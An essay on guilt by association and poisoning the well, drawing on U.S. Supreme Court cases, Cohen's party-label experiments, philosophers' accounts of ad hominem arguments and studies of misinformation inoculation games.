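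The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the prosecution should not have used this evidence. Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, wrote that the statement did not establish what the Delaware gang believed or whether it had done anything violent. Racism had no visible connection with the crime either, since Dawson and Kisner were both white. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which the killer of a white hitchhiker had belonged to a group called the Black Liberation Army and wanted to start a race war. In Dawson's case, the evidence showed only his "abstract beliefs", which the First Amendment protects.

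According to The Roanoke Times, Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, argued that membership in a prison gang is evidence of bad character because such gangs exist to promote "criminal or deviant" conduct. This is plausible as a claim about probabilities, and many jurors would probably have assumed it. But the prosecution hadn't proved it. Prosecutors had planned to call an expert to testify that the gang was associated with drugs and violent escapes and advocated murdering fellow inmates, but they gave this up in exchange for the agreed statement. Rehnquist said that such testimony, if credible, would have made it "a much different case".

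*Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957) concerned a much older association. Rudolph Schware had joined the Young Communist League in 1932, when he was 18, and finally left the Communist Party in 1940. In 1953 he applied to take New Mexico's bar examination, and the examiners refused to let him because they doubted his moral character. Besides his party membership, they cited several arrests, none of which had led to a trial, and his use of false names in the 1930s. He said he had used the names to get work from employers who discriminated against Jews.

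The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Schware. Justice Hugo Black noted that the Communist Party had been lawful and on the ballot in most states, and that many people had joined it out of desperation or hope during the Depression. Even if some members had illegal aims, he reasoned, nobody could assume that all of them did. The examiners had called no witnesses, while Schware had produced his rabbi, letters from his law professors and from nearly every member of his graduating class, and a record of honourable army service. He had also told the dean of the law school about his past when he enrolled. In a separate opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that a youthful attraction to communism might show "a woolly mind", but thought it far too dogmatic to infer a questionable character from it fifteen years later.

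Schware's witnesses made his past associations less important, much as checking an argument makes the speaker's trustworthiness less important. A party card from 1940 might have been some evidence of a man's character if nothing else was known about him, but the examiners had plenty of recent evidence about Schware himself, all of it good. The jury in Abel's case had no comparable way to find out what Ehle had told Mills in prison, so Mills's motive for lying still mattered a great deal.

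The rulings also differ in what the association had to prove. In Abel's case it only had to make the jury more doubtful about one witness, and Rehnquist stressed that Mills faced no penalty except disbelief. Delaware used an association to help justify an execution, and New Mexico used one to keep a man out of his profession. A likelihood ratio high enough to justify some extra doubt may be far too low for either of those. It may still be high enough to justify asking about the association. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, California's refusal to admit another applicant to the bar, Raphael Konigsberg, who would not say whether he had been a Communist.

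### Judging a proposal by its backers

Voters have far less time than jurors. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that voters may reasonably judge a proposal partly by who supports it (*Hidden Slippery Slope Risk and the Ad Hominem Heuristic*, The Volokh Conspiracy, taken from a 2003 law review article). His main example is a voter who favours abortion rights and learns that an anti-abortion group is backing a modest measure. She may not mind the measure itself, but she worries that it will lead to a broader restriction. The group probably knows more than she does about what will be proposed next and whether it could pass. Volokh thinks the group's support is a good enough reason for her to vote no, unless the measure has a clear benefit or she can see that it is unlikely to lead further.

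He admits that the habit has drawbacks. Voters may reject useful small reforms because they fear what comes next, and politicians may spend their time demonising each other's supporters.

An anti-abortion group might support the modest measure for its own sake, whether or not it expected more restrictions to follow. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, so the group's support would be only weak evidence that more restrictions are coming. The support would be stronger evidence if the measure seemed pointless on its own, which is one of the warning signs Volokh mentions.

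Volokh's voter uses the backers as a substitute for details she has no time to study. Geoffrey Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), tested what happens when people have the details. His first experiment used 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare. Each read a made-up newspaper report about one of two welfare plans. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance, food stamps and help with housing. The stringent plan paid $250 a month, with partial insurance and no food stamps or housing help, and stopped after a year and a half. Both were more extreme than nearly any real programme. The report also said that 95% of Democrats and only 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan, or the reverse.

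The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Their average ratings were:

| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a harsh plan from their own party much better than a generous one from the other party, while conservatives preferred a generous plan from their own party to a harsh one from the other. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinions, the students rated the details of the plan 5.71 out of 7, their own philosophy of government 5.88, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25.

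In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, students who read the plans without party labels did respond to the content, preferring the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31. When the stringent plan was labeled Democratic and the generous one Republican, they preferred the stringent plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who rated themselves as knowing a lot about welfare were swayed by the labels as much as the rest.

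These results don't show that the students were irrational to use the labels. Real parties seldom endorse plans so far from their usual positions, so a liberal who read that nearly every House Democrat supported a $250 benefit might have suspected that the report was incomplete. The table also shows that both groups of students rated plans more highly when the supporting party was going against its usual leanings. This hints at sensible reasoning, because such support is better evidence of merit than support a party would have given anyway. One possible explanation Cohen mentions is that people trust those who speak against their own biases.

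But voters are supposed to set Volokh's heuristic aside when they can see what a proposal contains, and Cohen's participants mostly didn't. In his fourth experiment, Cohen gave 49 liberal students a report on a job-training programme and asked them to write an editorial for or against it. Without party labels, 76% wrote in favour. When the report added that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against, and 54% of the editorials presented it as mainly stringent, for example as a way of pushing poor people into menial jobs, compared with 16% without the labels. The label had changed what the students thought they were judging, so reading the details was no longer an independent check on the label.

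Cohen's participants were all undergraduates, and he accepts that older people might be more or less loyal to their party's line. He adds that a plan extreme enough could probably have overcome the labels. And because the reports gave both parties' positions, he can't tell how much the students were following their own party and how much they were reacting against the other.

The students in the fourth experiment thought the party's position influenced other people more than themselves. They rated its effect at 3.43 on themselves, 5.24 on the average Democrat at their university and 5.61 on the average Republican. Aikin expects a similar bias when people judge personal attacks, and predicts that they will tend to find an attack relevant when it hurts someone they disagree with and irrelevant when it hurts someone they like. A critic can test for this bias by imagining the same association,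 with the same evidence, on their own side.

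## Is it always wrong to discredit a speaker in advance?

Someone who poisons the well wants the audience to judge a speaker's arguments before hearing them, whereas Cohen's students read the welfare plans before rejecting them. In his 2006 paper, Walton describes poisoning the well as a tactic for silencing an opponent who has a right to argue because both sides have agreed to discuss the issue. The opponent can still talk, but nothing she says can move the discussion forward.

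On this account, an attacker's remark can be wrong to make even if it is true. The account covers only people who have agreed to a discussion. A woman who throws away a tobacco company's leaflet unread violates nobody's rights, since she never agreed to discuss smoking with the company. An article in *Scientific American* uses "poisoning the well" more loosely, for reminding people that Tom Cruise is a Scientologist before they have formed an opinion of his film. The reminder may be unfair to the film, but Walton's analysis doesn't cover it because Cruise isn't arguing with anyone.

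In his 1998 book on the ad hominem, Walton set out a version that starts from an association:

1. The speaker belongs to group *G*.
2. *G* is a partisan group that pushes only its own point of view.
3. So nobody can have an open-minded discussion with a member of *G*.
4. So the speaker's arguments are not worth hearing.

Ordinary guilt by association may only reduce the weight of an argument, but here the listener stops listening. Line 3 doesn't follow from line 2, because a trade union exists to press for higher pay, yet its negotiator may still admit that one of her figures is wrong. Nor does line 4 follow from line 3. A campaigner against a dam may be incapable of changing his mind and still be right that the engineers missed a fault line, and an open-minded listener can learn this from him.

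Fallacy Files holds that poisoning the well is not strictly a fallacy, because it is not an argument. It calls the move a "logical boobytrap" that tempts the audience to commit an ad hominem fallacy themselves. This account fits one of the site's examples, "Only an ignoramus would disagree with fluoridating water", which is an insult with no conclusion. It fits Kingsley's case less well, because he gave reasons and drew the conclusion himself. Poisoning the well seems to involve an argument in some cases but not in others.

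The two accounts also assign blame differently. According to Fallacy Files, nobody has reasoned badly if the audience ignores the insult and listens carefully, but on Walton's account the attacker has still tried to take away something the opponent was entitled to.

### What the charge does to a reply

A reply is evidence of a speaker's honesty only if an honest speaker is more likely to give it than a dishonest one. Suppose £900 is missing from a tennis club's account, and a member thinks the treasurer is as likely to have stolen it as to be innocent. The treasurer then gives a clear, detailed explanation. If 80% of innocent treasurers could give one that good, but only 40% of thieves could, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the member should now be about 67% sure that he is innocent.

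But suppose a rival has warned her that the treasurer is a practised liar with an answer for everything. If she believes this, she will expect a good explanation from him 80% of the time, whether he is honest or a thief. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a good explanation leaves her estimate of the chance that he is a thief at 50%.

A harsher warning would be that a good explanation shows he has rehearsed it. If she expects a polished account from 80% of thieves and only 40% of innocent treasurers, then hearing one lowers her confidence in him from 50% to 33%. Newman complained of this when he said that his best replies would do him the most harm. But on the same figures, a muddled explanation would come from 60% of innocent treasurers and 20% of thieves, so it ought to raise her confidence to 75%, which accusers rarely accept.

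Before the treasurer speaks, she should put the probability of a polished account at 60% and a muddled one at 40%. Averaging 33% and 75% with those weights gives 50%, where she started. She therefore can't reasonably expect to trust him less no matter what he says. If she does expect that, she should already trust him less, and she needs evidence for that other than his reply.

The milder warning, that the speaker lies well, may be true. But it makes the listener's verdict depend entirely on what she already believed, so the rival needs good evidence for the warning.

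Some replies also remain convincing despite the warning. If the bank sends the member a statement showing that the £900 went into the club's savings account, it doesn't matter how well the treasurer lies. The rival could say that the bank is lying too, but that is much less likely than one treasurer being dishonest.

### Speaking as a man, or as a white student

A treasurer accused of theft can answer with a bank statement, but a speaker disqualified because of sex or race has no comparable evidence to offer, since the speaker's sex or race is not in dispute.

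On 30 November 1979, during a debate on abortion in the Canadian House of Commons, a member said it was "really impossible" for a man to see the question from the woman's point of view, and that this was why she was concerned that there were not more women in the House to speak about it. Fallacy Files gives the remark as an example of poisoning the well. It interprets the remark as a claim that men should either make no judgement about abortion or keep it to themselves.

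Walton (1987), in *Informal Fallacies*, discusses a woman who responds to a man's argument about abortion by suggesting, as Walton reads her, that a man can't help taking a particular view of it. An opponent could reply that a woman can't help taking hers, since she could have an unwanted pregnancy. If both are right, neither side can respond to reasons and there is no point in arguing further. Walton adds that the man loses whatever he does. If he answers the charge, he drops his original argument, and if he ignores it, his argument no longer has much effect. Walton concludes that anyone accused in this way should always get a fair chance to reply.

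Both readings go further than her words. She said men lack a certain point of view, which is different from saying they can't help their opinions. She also asked for more women to speak, not for men to stop. Read this way, the remark is a reasonable complaint about who was missing from the debate. It would become poisoning the well if someone used it to dismiss what a male member said about the wording of a clause.

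Fallacy Files points out that one could always find a woman to make the same argument as a man. This is a good answer for arguments. But a legislature also needs testimony about abortion, for instance about what it is like to carry an unwanted pregnancy, and it matters who gives that testimony.

*Caution On Bias Arguments*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, argues that the person most affected by a decision often has the strongest motive to reason badly about it, but may also know the most about it. One example is a teacher debating a plumber about whether to cut teachers' pay. Another is a Jew debating King Edward about whether to expel all the Jews from England, where it would be perverse to discount the Jew's arguments because he has more at stake. Alexander finds no clear rule for when to trust the affected party more and when to trust them less, and he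 expects people to choose whichever suits their side.

Kotzee (2010), in *Poisoning the Well and Epistemic Privilege*, applies this difficulty to Walton's theory, using the example of a debate about affirmative action on a South African campus. Some philosophers hold that disadvantaged people are "epistemically privileged" in such debates, meaning that their position lets them know things about disadvantage that others miss. A black student may have noticed how lecturers treat her when they assume she got in on a lower mark, which a white student has never had reason to notice. If these philosophers are right, a speaker's background seems relevant to the debate, and raising it is less obviously a fallacy.

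Kotzee accepts that a speaker's background can sometimes be a legitimate issue, and he extends Walton's analysis to explain when. But he concludes that it is never legitimate to question someone's suitability to take part in a discussion just because of a broad fact such as race or gender.

This seems right, even if the claim about privileged knowledge is true. The black student's greater knowledge of how lecturers behave is a reason to listen to her, but not a reason to stop listening to the white student, who may have found that most of the places reserved by the policy go to applicants from expensive schools. Anyone with the admissions figures can check that. Race is also a crude guide to what someone has experienced, and it is easy to ask about the experience itself. Kotzee's conclusion still allows people to mention narrower facts about a speaker. If a speaker's brother is waiting for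 a place that depends on the policy, the audience may reasonably want to know, though the speaker should still be allowed to speak.

Manu Almagro Holgado and Amalia Haro Marchal (2024), in *Against the Neutral View of Poisoning the Well*, reject the idea that using a speaker's social identity to lower their credibility is always a fallacy. They argue that this idea rests on a highly problematic ideal of neutrality, and that such appeals don't always silence people. They conclude that poisoning the well is "many times, a virtuous move".

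This view has some merit. Audiences don't start out neutral, and if they already give men too much credit on some subject, a reminder may correct the error. Suppose a committee of men is deciding how much leave to allow after childbirth, and someone points out that none of them has ever given birth. That should make the members less sure of their own guesses about recovery, but it gives them no reason to ignore one another on the cost of the scheme. A reminder this limited doesn't poison the well, if that means making an audience distrust whatever a speaker says, so part of the disagreement is about how widely to apply the term.

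### Fair warnings

A warning can be fair even if it comes before the speaker has made a case. Medical journals disclose an author's payments from drug companies alongside the article, and many readers see the disclosure before the results. It gives readers a reason to look harder at how the authors chose their patients, but readers can still find that the study is sound.

Alexander thinks it is fair to point out a bias in public when the information is new to the listener, when the critic can quantify the bias, or when the critic can suggest a less biased source. A listener may not know that a drug's manufacturer ran the trial, for example, but a straight man already knows that he is straight. Suggesting a less biased source, such as a laboratory with no links to the company, is especially useful, because a listener who is told only that all economists are biased towards capitalism has no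 obvious next step.

A record of false statements can justify a stronger warning, but only about statements of the same kind. If a minister has given wrong crime figures in three speeches, a journalist may fairly tell viewers to check the figures in the fourth. The record has little bearing on whether the minister has correctly described the text of a bill, and viewers can read that text themselves.

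Sometimes a person may reasonably refuse a discussion. Macagno says that two people can try to persuade each other only if each can understand the other's arguments and is willing to consider a different opinion. If one of them can't or won't do this, the other may stop. He quotes Aristotle's advice not to argue with everyone, because with some people "any argument is bound to degenerate". The kind of conversation also matters, because an accusation of bias makes sense in a discussion meant to find the better view but would be ridiculous in a negotiation, where each side is expected to pursue its own interests.

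Macagno considers a refusal fallacious when the other person isn't being abusive and the speaker only wants to avoid a difficult question or escape the burden of proof, the duty to give reasons for what one claims. In his example, a journalist asked Silvio Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister, about the alleged bribery of a witness named Mills. The journalist suggested that if Berlusconi was innocent, it might be better to give up his immunity and stand trial. Berlusconi denied that there had been any payment, then said he would answer no more questions "because you are biased". Macagno points out that Berlusconi never proved this bias, and that the accusation also discredited any other journalist who might ask the same thing.

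Proof that the questioner was biased would not have helped Berlusconi much. An impartial journalist could have asked the same question, and viewers wanted to judge the answer, which they could do without trusting whoever asked.

Macagno's conditions are about how a particular person behaves in a discussion. In Walton's group-bias version, the critic ignores that behavior and infers from the person's group membership that they won't listen. A critic who suspects that someone won't listen can often find out by asking what would change their mind.

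### Do warnings help people tell true from false?

Psychologists have studied whether warning people about misinformation helps them recognise it. These warnings are only partly like poisoning the well, because they usually concern misleading techniques or false news in general, not a named speaker. But they carry a similar risk that people will believe less of everything.

Much of this research draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. The theory holds that exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument helps people resist the full-strength version later, much as a vaccine protects against a disease. In the online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players learn some common techniques for producing misinformation. Researchers typically asked people to rate true and fake news items before and after playing, and often compared them with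 people who had played Tetris or done nothing.

A test of whether a game helps people tell true headlines from fake ones has to count the true ones they reject as well as the fake ones. Suppose a man reads 100 true headlines and 100 fake ones, and rejects 20 of the true ones and 60 of the fake ones. After playing the game, he rejects 75 of the fake ones. If he still rejects only 20 true ones, he has become better at telling them apart. If he now rejects 34 true ones, he is no better at it on a standard measure, and has only become more suspicious.

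Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of the two games with a method that separates these effects. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, only more likely to call any item false. They also cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020), in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. That warning is the closest of these to Kingsley's doubt about "every word", since it gave people nothing in particular to look for.

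The newest meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, is more encouraging. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both made people better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of news in general.

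The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If their fake items were unrealistically easy to spot, for example, pooling the experiments would not remove the problem. Stafford also mentions an independent 2024 study, with its own data, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling real items from fake ones.
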